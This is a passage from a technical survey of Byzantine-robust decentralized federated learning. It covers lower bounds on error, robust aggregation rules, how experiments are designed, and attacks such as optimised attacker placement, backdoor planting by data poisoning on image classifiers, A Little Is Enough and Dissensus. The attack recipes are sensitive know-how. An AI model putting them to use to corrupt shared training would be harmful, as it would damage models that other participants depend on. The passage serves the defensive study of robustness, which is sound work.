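Honest nodes can miss the right answer even when the share of attackers is below the breakdown point. In the earlier example, the data of nodes A, B, C and D favour the values 6, 12, 18 and 36. This time, all four can communicate with each other and one of them may be Byzantine, which is within the one-third limit.

The honest average is 12 if D is the Byzantine node and 22 if A is. The four reported values are the same in both cases, so any given rule for combining them must return the same number in both. The number with the smallest worst-case error is 17, which is off by 5 either way. Nobody can determine from these four values alone whether D is an attacker or an honest node with unusual data.

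The same reasoning gives a minimum error for any fully connected group. Let $f$ of $n$ nodes report some value $D$ and the rest report 0, and suppose that up to $f$ nodes may be Byzantine. If the nodes reporting $D$ are Byzantine, the honest average is 0. If they are honest, and $f$ of the others are Byzantine, it is $fD/(n-f)$. A rule must be wrong by at least half this gap in one of the two cases. In the second case, the mean squared distance of the honest values from their average is

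$$\zeta^2 = \frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}\,D^2,$$

and squaring half the gap gives a minimum squared error of

$$\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,\zeta^2.$$

With one possible attacker among 29 nodes, no rule can guarantee an error below about 10% of $\zeta$, a measure of the typical spread of the honest values. With nine, just below the one-third limit, this bound rises to about 45%. If the honest nodes all hold the same kind of data, $\zeta$ is zero and so is the bound, because the attacker can't disguise false values as normal variation among honest nodes.

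On sparse networks, the size of the floor is less clear. The results of He and colleagues and Gaucher and colleagues are upper bounds on the error of particular algorithms, so their terms in $\zeta^2$ that don't shrink as training goes on may be larger than the unavoidable error. When nodes exchange models several times between training steps, the term in Gaucher and colleagues' bound is of the order of $\delta\zeta^2/\gamma$, as long as $\delta=2\rho b/\mu$ is well below 1. With a single exchange per step, it is of the order of $\zeta^2/\gamma^2$ and stays above zero even with no attackers, so part of it must come from the method of analysis or from sparse communication. Gaucher and colleagues note that tight lower bounds do exist for systems with a trusted server.

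### Choosing which nodes to compromise

The examples so far have fixed the attackers' positions, but a real attacker may be able to choose which computers to break into. The theorem suggests looking for a placement that leaves the honest subgraph easy to cut and puts as much Byzantine weight as possible next to some honest node. Gaucher and colleagues ended by asking which nodes an attacker should corrupt in a given network.

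Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, take up this problem from a different direction. Instead of looking at what remains of the honest subgraph, they estimate how much false information reaches the honest nodes before training ends. If $W$ is the matrix of averaging weights, the entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the share of node $k$'s value that has reached node $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. For a set $\mathcal{B}$ of Byzantine nodes and $T$ rounds, their score is

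$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{B}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is again the set of honest nodes.

In the ring of six nodes from the previous section, every node gives a weight of ⅓ to itself and to each neighbour. Over two rounds, attackers at nodes 1 and 2 score about 0.39, while attackers at nodes 1 and 4, on opposite sides, score 0.67. The neighbouring pair scores less because the score counts only influence on honest nodes, and much of each attacker's influence falls on the other attacker.

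Trying every possible placement is impractical in larger networks. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore add attackers one at a time, choosing the node that raises the score most, and then swap single nodes until no swap raises the score further. To do this, the attacker needs a complete map of the network but doesn't have to run any training.

The method was tested on networks of 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, that learned to recognise handwritten digits over 30 rounds. The honest nodes used plain averaging and all held the same kind of data. In one attack, the Byzantine nodes added the same large vector to their models in every round. In the other, a backdoor attack by data poisoning, they trained on images that had a small white square in the corner and were falsely labelled as zeros. The backdoor attack succeeds when the square makes an honest node's model classify another digit as a zero.

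The effect of the attackers' placement depended on the network. In a network with a dense core and a sparse periphery, random placement lowered the honest nodes' accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, and optimised placement lowered it by 21. The backdoor worked on 17% of test images with random placement and 61% with optimised placement. Placement made little difference in a network of ten small cliques with evenly spread links between them, because all the positions were about equally good. There, the backdoor worked on 41% of test images with random placement and 45% with optimised placement, and the loss of accuracy hardly changed.

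Simple rules for picking targets were unreliable. Compromising the nodes with the most links worked well in networks with a few hubs. In networks that link nodes by physical distance, it spread the backdoor slightly less effectively than random placement, probably because the best-connected nodes tend to be close together. An earlier strategy by Piaseczny and colleagues, which keeps the attackers far apart, had roughly the opposite strengths.

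The most worrying result concerns BALANCE, a robust rule under which a node accepts only models close enough to its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei reproduced two networks from its original evaluation, each with four Byzantine nodes out of 20, and changed only the attackers' positions. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16% to 82% on a ring. The score assumes plain averaging, so a placement designed against BALANCE could be even more effective.

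This is still a comparison of particular attacks, and a Byzantine node could send far worse than poisoned data. Gabrielli and Tolomei cap the total number of Byzantine nodes, whereas the theorems cap the Byzantine weight at each honest node and require a connected honest subgraph. In a ring where each node has two neighbours, four attackers split the honest nodes into separate groups unless all four are side by side. Optimising the attackers' placement can therefore take a network outside the conditions of every guarantee discussed here without adding any attackers.

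## How defences limit the effect of an arbitrary message

A node can't stop a Byzantine neighbour from sending an arbitrary message, but it can combine the models it receives in a way that limits the damage any single message can do. Researchers call this robust aggregation.

In the earlier example, a node holds 2, receives 4 and 6 from honest neighbours and −12 from a Byzantine one, and gives each value a weight of ¼. A plain average gives 0, and the attacker could have made it any other number by sending a different value. If the Byzantine neighbour had no link to the node, and the node added the spare weight to its own value, the result would be (2 + 2 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3.5. A good rule should give a result near 3.5 even though the node can't tell which of the three messages is false.

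### Trimmed mean and median

The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately. The node sorts the $n$ values it has for that parameter, discards a fraction $\beta$ of them at each end, and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{TM}_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{i\in U_k} [x_i]_k,$$

where $U_k$ is the set of nodes whose values for parameter $k$ survive. With $\beta=¼$, the node in the example discards −12 and 6, and the average of 2 and 4 is 3. (With four values and one discarded at each end, the trimmed mean is the same as the median.)

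The node must choose $\beta$ in advance, and $\beta$ must be at least the Byzantine share of the values. If it is, a false value can survive only if it has honest values on both sides, so it can't move the result outside the honest range.

Krum, a rule from the 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each received model by its squared distances to the models nearest to it. The node adopts only the model with the lowest score, so it discards a lot of honest information.

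He and colleagues point out that trimmed means and medians treat a node's own model like any other, although it's the only one the node can be sure of. They tested this on a ring of five honest nodes with the same kind of data. When every node had two Byzantine neighbours, its own model and those of its two honest neighbours were still a majority, and the trimmed mean sometimes withstood the attack. So did the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the models. Adding a third Byzantine neighbour to just one of the five nodes ruined training for the whole ring under both rules.

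Robust averaging is less reliable in sparse networks, even when most nodes are honest. A node's neighbours are a small and often unrepresentative sample of the network, and Gaucher and colleagues note that a robust average of their models is therefore a biased estimate of the overall mean. If most of a node's neighbours belong to the same tightly connected group, the averaging rule discards the one link that brings information from the rest of the network.

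### Clipping each message

ClippedGossip, the method of He and colleagues, starts from the node's own model. The node works out the difference between each neighbour's model and its own, and shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau_i$ to exactly that length. The direction stays the same. Then it averages as usual:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\big(x_i^t+\mathrm{Clip}(x_j^t-x_i^t,\tau_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Clip}(z,\tau)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Big)z.$$

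In the example, the three differences are +2, +4 and −14. With a radius of 2, they become +2, +2 and −2, so the node moves to 2 + ¼(2 + 2 − 2) = 2.5.

Byzantine neighbours have a total weight of at most $b$, and each can pull the node by at most $\tau$ before weighting, so together they can move it by at most $b\tau$, which is ½ here. A message of −1,000,000 does as much damage as −12. The same argument applies to a model with a million parameters because $\tau$ limits the length of the whole difference, however the attacker divides it among the parameters.

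However, the node has also shortened the honest 6. A smaller radius would further reduce the attacker's influence, but the node would also take in less of what its honest neighbours have learned. With a radius of zero, it would be training alone.

No fixed radius works in every situation. If all the honest nodes have agreed on 4, a radius of 2 still lets the attacker move our node by ½ every round, so the agreement never holds. Gaucher and colleagues exclude constant thresholds from their robustness guarantee because the threshold has to adapt to the models the node receives.

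He et al. derive a radius by balancing two errors. Let $d_j$ be the distance between node $i$'s model and that of an honest neighbour $j$, and let $b_i$ be the Byzantine weight at node $i$.

- The attackers contribute an error of at most $b_i\tau$.
- Clipping neighbour $j$ shortens an honest difference by $d_j-\tau$, which is never more than $d_j^2/\tau$. Over all honest neighbours, this adds up to at most $\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j W_{ij}d_j^2$.

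The first bound grows with $\tau$ and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$\tau_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{b_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}W_{ij}\,d_j^2}.$$

In the example, the radius is $\sqrt{4\times 5}$, or about 4.47. The node leaves both honest messages unchanged, shortens −14 to −4.47 and moves to 2.38. If the honest nodes agree, the radius is zero and the attacker can't move any of them.

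With this radius, He and colleagues prove that the mean squared distance of the honest models from their original mean shrinks by a factor of at most

$$\big(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{b}\,\big)^2$$

in each exchange. The spectral gap $\gamma$ describes gossip among the honest nodes alone, which would multiply their distance from the mean by at most $1-\gamma$. The attackers can undo some of this progress, by at most $c\sqrt b$.

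The exchange is guaranteed to help only if $c\sqrt b$ is smaller than $\gamma$. The proof uses $c=\sqrt{32}$, so $b$ must be below $\gamma^2/32$. This limit is about 3% in a very well connected network, and it falls quickly as $\gamma$ falls. He et al. write that their method provably tolerates 10% attackers at $\gamma=0.35$, but with the constant in their proof, the limit at that $\gamma$ is only about 0.4%.

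Their consensus-error simulation, mentioned earlier, also compared the rule with the older ones. Two honest nodes held 0, two held 200, and each of the two in the middle had a Byzantine node attached. The attackers nudged each node slightly away from its honest neighbours. By changing the link weights, He and colleagues varied the Byzantine weight from 5% to 50% and made the network better or worse connected.

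The trimmed mean and the median left a large error even when $b$ was small and the network well connected. ClippedGossip always left a smaller one. A median gets stuck in such a layout because a middle node that holds 0 may have one honest neighbour at 0, another at 200 and an attacker whose value is close to 0. The median of these is about 0, so the node never moves towards 100, the true mean. A trimmed mean that accounted for link weights did better, but its error was still larger than ClippedGossip's.

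### The radius depends on who is honest

The formula for $\tau_i$ sums over honest neighbours only, so the theorem requires a node to know which neighbours are honest. A node that knew this could ignore the others. The consensus-error test also used this radius, so it measures what clipping could achieve with information that no real node has.

For practical use, He and colleagues propose a substitute. The node takes the models closest to its own until their total weight reaches $1-b$, and it applies a similar formula to those:

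$$\tau_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{S}_i}W_{ij}\,d_j^2}.$$

If the node counts its own model towards the total, the three closest values in the example are 2, 4 and 6. The radius is then $\sqrt5$, about 2.24. This is half the proven radius, because the practical formula doesn't divide by $b$.

An attacker can make the practical radius smaller by imitating the node. If it sends 2, that value replaces the 6 among the closest three, the radius drops to 1, and the node moves only to 2.5. It is much harder to make the radius larger than the honest distances allow, because a distant message is left out of the set. The rule therefore tends to make the radius too small rather than too large, and He and colleagues accept the slightly slower convergence that results.

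The theorem doesn't cover this practical rule, so the evidence for it is experimental. The experiments used two cliques of five honest nodes, each with one Byzantine node added, and tested fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 against three attacks. Accuracy was similar throughout, and the practical rule did well in every case, which suggests the method isn't sensitive to the choice of radius. The experiments don't show what an attack designed against the practical rule could do.

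### Thresholds that need only a bound on the weight

Gaucher and colleagues set the threshold without identifying anyone. They write a whole family of defences in one form. With $d_j=x_j-x_i$ now standing for the difference itself, a node updates its model by

$$x_i^+ = x_i+\eta\,F\big((w_{ij},d_j)_j\big),$$

where the sum runs over its neighbours if $F$ is the plain weighted sum, which gives ordinary gossip. A robust $F$ should come close to what the sum over honest neighbours alone would have been. Their requirement is that

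$$\Big\|F-\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}w_{ij}d_j\Big\|^2\le \rho\,b\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}w_{ij}\|d_j\|^2$$

whenever the Byzantine neighbours weigh at most $b$. The permitted error shrinks as the node and its honest neighbours approach agreement, and a smaller $\rho$ means a better rule.

One member of the family is the geometric trimmed sum (GTS). The node ranks its neighbours by distance, discards the most distant ones up to a total weight of $b$, and adds up the rest:

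$$\mathrm{GTS}=\sum_{j\ \text{kept}}w_{ij}\,d_j.$$

If the cut falls in the middle of a neighbour's weight, the node keeps the part below the cut. In a complete network with equal weights, this rule is Nearest Neighbour Averaging, an existing method by Farhadkhani and colleagues.

With $b=¼$ and a step size $\eta$ of 1, the node in the example discards the difference of −14 and moves to 2 + ¼(2 + 4) = 3.5, the same result as without an attacker. But if the attacker sends −1 instead, the honest 6 becomes the most distant value. The node then discards the 6 and moves to 2 + ¼(2 − 3) = 1.75, so a moderate false value does more damage under this rule than an extreme one.

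CS+, the clipped sum that Gaucher and colleagues recommend, shortens the distant messages instead of discarding them:

$$\mathrm{CS}_+=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{Clip}(d_j,\tau_+),\qquad \tau_+=\max\Big\{\tau\ge0:\sum_{j:\,\|d_j\|\ge\tau}w_{ij}\ge 2b\Big\}.$$

The threshold is the largest distance such that the neighbours at least that far away have a total weight of $2b$ or more. In the example, $2b$ is ½, the weight of two neighbours, so the threshold is the second-largest distance, 4. The differences become +2, +4 and −4, and the node moves to 2 + ¼(2 + 4 − 4) = 2.5.

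The rule works because of the factor of two. Of the weight at or beyond the threshold, at most $b$ is Byzantine, so honest neighbours with a weight of at least $b$ are also that far away. Hence $b\tau_+^2\le\sum_{\text{honest}}w_{ij}\|d_j\|^2$. The attackers can contribute at most $b\tau_+$, and the square of this is at most $b\sum_{\text{honest}}w_{ij}\|d_j\|^2$. However extreme their messages, attackers can't raise the threshold above distances that honest nodes have produced. Gaucher and colleagues prove that CS+ has $\rho=2$, after allowing for the honest messages that the rule also shortens. For GTS they prove $\rho=4$.

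The table shows how each rule affects the node that holds 2 and receives 4, 6 and a fourth value. In the last column, the fourth value comes from an honest neighbour with unusual data, so the nodes are trying to reach a mean of 12.

| Rule | Result if the fourth value is −12 | Possible results over all fourth values | Result if it is an honest 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | Any number | 12 |
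| Median or trimmed mean | 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| Clipping at radius 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GTS | 3.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CS+ | 2.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 4.5 |

GTS gives the best result against a message of −12, but an attacker that knows the rule can push the result 2 away from the benchmark of 3.5, while CS+ is never off by more than 1. A fixed radius of 2 looks even better, but only because it happens to suit these numbers. If the honest values were a hundred times larger, the same radius would hardly let the node move.

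### How much Byzantine weight each guarantee allows

The guarantee stated earlier for algorithms of this form requires $2\rho b<\mu$, which becomes $4b<\mu$ for CS+ and $8b<\mu$ for GTS. In a complete network with equal weights, the CS+ condition requires more than four honest nodes for every Byzantine one, so just under a fifth of all nodes may be Byzantine. The GTS condition allows just under a ninth, compared with the universal limit of a third.

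Gaucher and colleagues reach the universal limit, with $\rho=1$, using rules that include a clipped sum whose threshold depends on knowing who is honest. The gap between a third and a fifth for CS+ therefore comes from having to set the threshold without that knowledge, not from clipping itself. The clipping radius of He and colleagues depends on the same unavailable knowledge but achieves only $\rho=4$.

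Here is what the conditions mean for 100 honest nodes that all have links to each other and to every attacker.

| Rule | What a node must know | Condition | Most attackers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with the best threshold | $b$, and which neighbours are honest | $2b<\mu$ | 49 |
| CS+ | $b$ | $4b<\mu$ | 24 |
| GTS | $b$ | $8b<\mu$ | 12 |
| ClippedGossip, by its original proof | $b$, and which neighbours are honest | $b<\gamma^2/32$ | 3 |

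The newer analysis raises the number of attackers that ClippedGossip provably tolerates from 3 to 12 without changing the algorithm, so part of the gap between the rules comes from the proofs. A 2023 rule by Wu and colleagues tolerates even fewer. According to Gaucher and colleagues, its condition is $8b\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|}\le\mu$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of honest nodes. This allows only one attacker here, and the share of attackers the rule tolerates falls as honest nodes join.

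The differences are larger on sparse networks. The original condition for ClippedGossip in effect requires $b$ to be smaller than $\gamma\mu$ divided by a large constant, and $\gamma$ shrinks quickly as a network grows or becomes easier to cut. CS+ avoids the factor of $\gamma$, but it still can't help a network that is nearly in two pieces. In the earlier example of two cliques of ten, where each node has one link to the other clique, $\mu$ is 2, so the condition $4b<\mu$ rules out even one Byzantine neighbour of weight 1.

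The conditions also presuppose weights that attackers can't inflate. One common scheme has each node announce how many neighbours it has and gives a link the weight

$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{\max(n_i,n_j)+1},$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the two announced numbers. A Byzantine node can gain weight by understating its number, but as He and colleagues note, its weight at node $i$ can never exceed $1/(n_i+1)$. With these weights each node needs only local information, and Gaucher and colleagues show that a communication step of ½ is then always small enough.

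Random sampling during training makes gradients noisy, which spreads the honest models out. Every threshold described here widens with that spread, so an attacker's message can have a larger effect. Both teams therefore have each node step along a running average of its recent gradients (momentum) instead of the latest one, which evens out much of the noise. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) uses increasingly large samples of data as training progresses, because true gradients become small near the end and noise matters more.

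### Judging models by their performance

UBAR, originally called MOZI, is the defence by Guo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that shortlists the nearest models and then tests them on the node's own data. A node $i$ shortlists a fraction $\rho_i$ of its neighbours. ($\rho_i$ is the assumed share of honest neighbours and has nothing to do with the $\rho$ above.) It then keeps the models whose loss on a sample of its training data is no higher than that of its own model:

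$$\mathcal{N}_i^r=\{\,j \text{ shortlisted}: \ell(x_j,\xi_i)\le \ell(x_i,\xi_i)\,\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\xi_i$ is the sample. If no model passes, the node keeps the shortlisted one with the lowest loss. It then averages the models it kept and mixes the result with its own model.

For the four values, suppose the node's data favour the value 1, it shortlists two of its three neighbours, and it gives its own model half the weight in the mixture. When the attacker sends −12, the node shortlists 4 and 6. Neither is better than its own 2, so it takes the better of them, 4, and moves to 3 before its next training step.

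El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the method assumes attackers send models with a high loss, whereas a Byzantine node may send anything. An attacker can craft a model that has a low loss on the honest node's incomplete data but performs badly on everyone else's. In the example, the attacker would send 1. The shortlist is then 1 and 4, only 1 passes the loss test, and the node moves to 1.5, away from its honest neighbours. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the technique doesn't apply to heterogeneous data, because a node's own loss is then a biased guide to the loss the network is trying to reduce.

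The case for the method depends on all nodes drawing their data from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues assume this, and acknowledge that different kinds of data would make it hard to tell an attacker from an honest neighbour. If the data are alike, a model that performs well on one node's sample should usually perform well for the others. My example with 1 is then much weaker, since every node's data would favour roughly the same value.

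Guo and colleagues also argue that both tests are necessary. Sophisticated attacks produce harmful models that are close to honest ones, so a distance test alone misses them. Testing every neighbour's model on data would be slow, so the node tests only those shortlisted by distance. The node compares these models with its own, which no attacker can tamper with.

The experiments on UBAR give these claims limited support. In networks with 30 honest nodes, where Byzantine nodes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total, UBAR performed as well as training without an attack. This held on two image datasets and against three kinds of attack. At 50%, every other rule tested failed against the most sophisticated attack.

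The two-test defence has no stated assumption about the attacker's losses, but it also has no proof that training converges. A proof for every possible message would have to show that any message passing both tests is harmless. That's doubtful even with identical data distributions, because a backdoor, for instance, need not raise the loss on clean images.

The claim to handle any number of attackers also depends on $\rho_i$. Guo and colleagues suggest that a node that doesn't know how many of its neighbours are honest can assume just one and shortlist only the nearest model. An omniscient attacker could then send each node a copy of that node's own model. The copy is always nearest and its loss is never higher than the node's own, so the node would keep accepting it and learn nothing from anyone else, though it would be no worse off than if it trained alone.

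### What defences cost when nobody attacks

A node has to run its defence whether or not an attacker is present, so the defence can distort the result even when every neighbour is honest. In the last column of the first table, all the values are honest and their mean is 12, but every robust rule gives a result between 3.5 and 5. Clipping still lets the unusual neighbour shift the result a little in every round, while GTS ignores that neighbour for as long as it remains the most distant.

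He et al. tested defences without attackers on two cliques of ten nodes joined by one link. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, but one clique had only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean, the geometric median and MOZI, accuracy stalled at about 50% because the models learned only the digits in their own clique. Each node on the link received one model from the other clique and nine from its own, so the outside model looked like an outlier and had little influence. ClippedGossip passed information between the cliques as well as plain gossip did.

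They then tried two remedies. The first, bucketing, randomly pairs the received models and averages each pair before applying the defence, so that unusual models stand out less. This lifted the trimmed mean above 50%, but improved the geometric median by only a percentage point and MOZI hardly at all. The second was one extra link between the cliques, which nearly doubled the spectral gap, from 0.015 to 0.029. Gossip and ClippedGossip became faster, but the other three stayed at 50%. All five methods exceeded 50% only with both remedies.

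Giving both cliques the same mix of data doesn't always avoid the problem. He and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, again with no attackers. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, averaging the models within either clique gave a model with over 80% accuracy, but averaging across both cliques gave less than 30%. The cliques had reached different solutions, and averaging two accurate neural networks can produce an inaccurate one.

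Guo and colleagues found more mixed results on randomly connected networks of 30 to 50 honest nodes with similar data. UBAR and an adaptation of Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with a median, did slightly better than plain averaging. UBAR probably did better because it skips models that happen to be poor. The median failed to converge on either dataset with 50 nodes, and both Krum and a trimmed-mean method did badly on CIFAR-10.

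Defences also take computing time. In Guo and colleagues' simulation of 30 nodes, one round of local training took about 0.05 seconds, and so did plain averaging. The other rules needed more:

| Rule | Seconds to combine the models in one round |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.26 |
| Trimmed mean (BRIDGE) | 0.43 |
| UBAR | 0.55 |
| Krum | 4.36 |
| Bulyan | 16.22 |

Krum and Bulyan are slow because they compare every pair of received models, so the work grows with the square of the number of neighbours. UBAR compares each received model only with the node's own. ClippedGossip and CS+ do the same without UBAR's loss test, but they weren't part of this comparison.

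The rules that a node applies to its ordinary messages require no extra communication. But when data is heterogeneous, a single exchange per training step can leave a sizeable error. Gaucher and colleagues reduce this error by letting nodes exchange models repeatedly before they train again. The number of exchanges needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma$, so communication increases most in the networks that most need the extra exchanges.

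Stronger agreement slows training more. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study networks where every node can reach every other but messages may arrive late. Their faster algorithm averages the most closely grouped messages and needs at least $6f+1$ nodes to withstand $f$ attackers. It slowed training by a factor of up to 1.7 when nodes had similar data, and by almost three times as much when they didn't. Their second algorithm needs only $3f+1$ nodes, the fewest possible. It combines a trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol that stops a node from sending different messages to different neighbours, and it made training more than ten times slower.

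## How experiments stand in for every possible attack

A proof of robustness covers every message a Byzantine node could send, but an experiment can test only some of them. If $D(m)$ is the damage that a set of false messages $m$ does to the honest nodes, the worst case is the largest $D(m)$ over everything the attacker may send. An experiment measures $D$ for a few choices of $m$, so the largest value measured is a lower bound on the worst case, while a theorem gives an upper bound.

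An experiment that breaks a defence is therefore more informative than one the defence survives. A single permitted attack that ruins training proves that the defence doesn't protect against every attack in that setting, while a defence that survives ten attacks may still fail against an eleventh. Counting successes doesn't help much, because attackers don't choose at random, and one who knows the only attack in a hundred that works will use it.

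### Two ways to build a test

Most researchers simulate Byzantine nodes inside the protocol. They choose some positions in the network, program the nodes there to send false messages, and let the other nodes train as usual. This automatically keeps the attack within the threat model, because a simulated attacker can reach only its own neighbours, its messages carry only the weight of its links, and the damage spreads through gossip as it would in a real network. But the results cover only the behaviours the researchers thought to program, from the positions they chose.

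The other design leaves the attacker out. The researchers change some of the models that honest nodes are about to receive, without specifying a cause. Honest nodes would respond in the same way whether the changes came from a Byzantine neighbour, a hacked link or a faulty chip, so the test doesn't depend on any one assumption about the attacker. However, it may include combinations of changes that no attacker in the network could produce, such as false messages on links that don't connect to any Byzantine node.

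Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, came close to the second design in a system with a server. They measured how much error training can tolerate by shifting every parameter of every worker's model by a multiple of that parameter's standard deviation across the workers. On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations lowered it to 17.5%. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the same shifts lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 77.8%. The server used no defence, and none of the rules described earlier would have helped, because shifting every worker's value shifts the median by the same amount.

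Gaucher and colleagues use injection in their analysis. They write one robust exchange as ordinary gossip among the honest nodes plus a disturbance:

$$X^{t+1} = (I-\eta W)X^t + \eta E^t.$$

Each row of $X^t$ is one honest node's model, $W$ is the Laplacian of the honest subgraph, and $E^t$ is what the Byzantine messages still add after the defence is applied. Designing the attack means first looking for a harmful $E^t$ and then for messages that would produce it.

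Both designs need a limit on interference. In the example where a node holds 2 and receives 4, 6 and $m$, the median stays between 3 and 5 whatever $m$ is. If the tester also replaces the 6 and sets both false values to a large number $M$, the median is $(4+M)/2$, which grows without limit as $M$ grows. A node whose incoming messages are all false can protect itself only by ignoring them. An injection test must therefore limit the total weight of the changed messages at each node to $b$.

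If researchers inject the disturbance after the defence instead of before it, they need a different limit on its size. The robustness condition that Gaucher and colleagues set for defences already provides one, so a test could inject disturbances up to that size without choosing any messages. A defence that fails this test might still be safe in practice, because real messages may be unable to produce the disturbance that broke it.

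### Why the largest lie is rarely the worst

A bigger false value does more damage to a plain average, but this is not true of most defences. In the four-value example, distance trimming (GTS) discards the −12 and the node moves to 3.5, just as it would without an attacker. Sending −1,000 or −1,000,000 gives the same result, so an experiment that tried only these three values would find no damage.

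If the attacker sends −1.99, its value is 3.99 away from the node's own, while the honest 6 is 4 away. The node now discards the 6 and moves to

$$2+\tfrac14\,(2-3.99)\approx 1.50.$$

The error is about 2, the largest this rule permits here. Only values between −2 and 6 do any damage. If researchers drew messages at random from −1,000 to 1,000, 0.4% of them would fall in that range, and a test with 100 random messages would miss that range about two times out of three.

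Gaucher and colleagues warn that when an attack on a trimming rule is badly designed, the honest nodes remove the false messages and training proceeds as if nobody had attacked. The published graph would then look like evidence of robustness.

### Attacks that hide among honest differences

A Little Is Enough, an attack by Baruch and colleagues, keeps false values within the range of normal variation. Attackers usually use it to stop training from producing an accurate model. In each round, they estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every parameter and all send $\mu+z\sigma$. If their own data are similar to the honest workers', they can estimate both numbers from their own models without knowing the honest workers' data.

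The number $z$ sets the strength of the attack. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. They need two more for a majority, so they look for a value that at least two honest workers are likely to exceed. If exactly two do, the sorted list has 24 honest values at the bottom, the 24 false ones in the middle and two honest ones at the top, so the median is false. Baruch and colleagues calculate the share of workers that need not exceed the value, 48/50 or 0.96, and use a table of the normal distribution to convert it to a $z$ of about 1.75.

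That $z$ is slightly too large, since on average only one of 26 honest values lies so far out. He and colleagues use a version of the formula that counts only honest workers, which lowers $z$ to about 1.43. The formula is only a starting point. In their main experiments, Baruch and colleagues controlled 12 of 51 workers, for which their formula gives about 0.6, but their attack on MNIST succeeded with $z=1.5$.

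With a fifth of the workers corrupt and $z=1$, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These are percentages of the normal accuracy, which was only 59.6%. Averaging dilutes a small false value with all the honest ones, whereas Krum may select the false model whole. If an experiment used only this attack, plain averaging, which has no defence, would look better than all three defences.

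Baruch and colleagues also used the method to plant backdoors. The attackers train a model to mislabel images with a bright square in the corner, while a penalty in the loss function keeps its parameters close to the honest mean. On CIFAR-10, with 12 of 51 workers corrupt, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of marked images under the three defences. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, which an unsuspecting operator might not notice.

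On MNIST, the backdoor worked on only 37% of marked images under plain averaging when $z$ was 0.2. It worked on all of them after the researchers raised $z$ to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in the attackers' loss function, so testing only the first settings would have understated how effective the attack could be.

Fall of Empires, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, reverses the direction of training. As He and colleagues describe it, every attacker sends $-\varepsilon$ times the average honest gradient $g$. If a fraction $\beta$ of the workers is Byzantine, the plain average becomes

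$$(1-\beta-\beta\varepsilon)\,g.$$

With 20% attackers, the average changes sign only when $\varepsilon$ is greater than 4, so the attackers have to send large vectors. Against a rule such as Krum, which selects a single vector, any positive $\varepsilon$ works if the rule selects an attacker's vector. A small $\varepsilon$ works best here because it makes that selection more likely. When gradients are noisy, $-0.1g$ may be as close to many of the honest vectors as they are to each other.

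### Attacks that use the network

Both attacks were designed for systems with a server. Without a server, honest nodes also have to make their models agree with each other, and an attacker can try to prevent that.

In the Dissensus attack of He and colleagues, a Byzantine node $j$ works out where node $i$'s honest neighbours are about to pull it, and sends a message that pulls the other way:

$$x_j = x_i-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}W_{ik}(x_k-x_i)}{\sum_{k\ \text{Byzantine}}W_{ik}}.$$

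With $\varepsilon_i=1$, the two pulls cancel exactly under plain gossip, so node $i$ gains nothing from communication. With a larger $\varepsilon_i$, the node moves away from its honest neighbours. In the four-value example, the honest neighbours pull the node up by 1.5 after weighting, so the attacker sends $2-6\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$ this is −4, which distance trimming discards. With $\varepsilon=0.665$ it is −1.99, the value that did the most damage above.

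An earlier attack by Peng and Ling, called zero-sum, makes the messages a node receives add up to zero. In the example, the attacker would send −10. Such messages are often far from the node's own model and therefore easy to detect, as He et al. point out. Dissensus can work with messages very close to the node's model.

Gaucher and colleagues argue that Dissensus is short-sighted, because it drives neighbours apart as fast as possible in the next exchange and ignores later ones. Suppose A, B and C form a chain with links of weight 1, hold the values 9, 6 and 11, and each have a Byzantine neighbour. Dissensus pushes them in the direction (3, −8, 5), moving B down and the other two up because B is below both its neighbours. But one exchange among the honest nodes with a communication step of ⅓ would shrink a disturbance of (3, −8, 5) to about (−0.67, 0, 0.67), because A and C both pull B back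 at once.

Their Spectral Heterogeneity attack uses the pattern of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly. This pattern is the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector $e$ of the Laplacian that belongs to the algebraic connectivity $\mu$. Its positive and negative entries split the network into two poorly connected parts. The attack pushes the honest models in the direction

$$a = e\,e^{\top}X,$$

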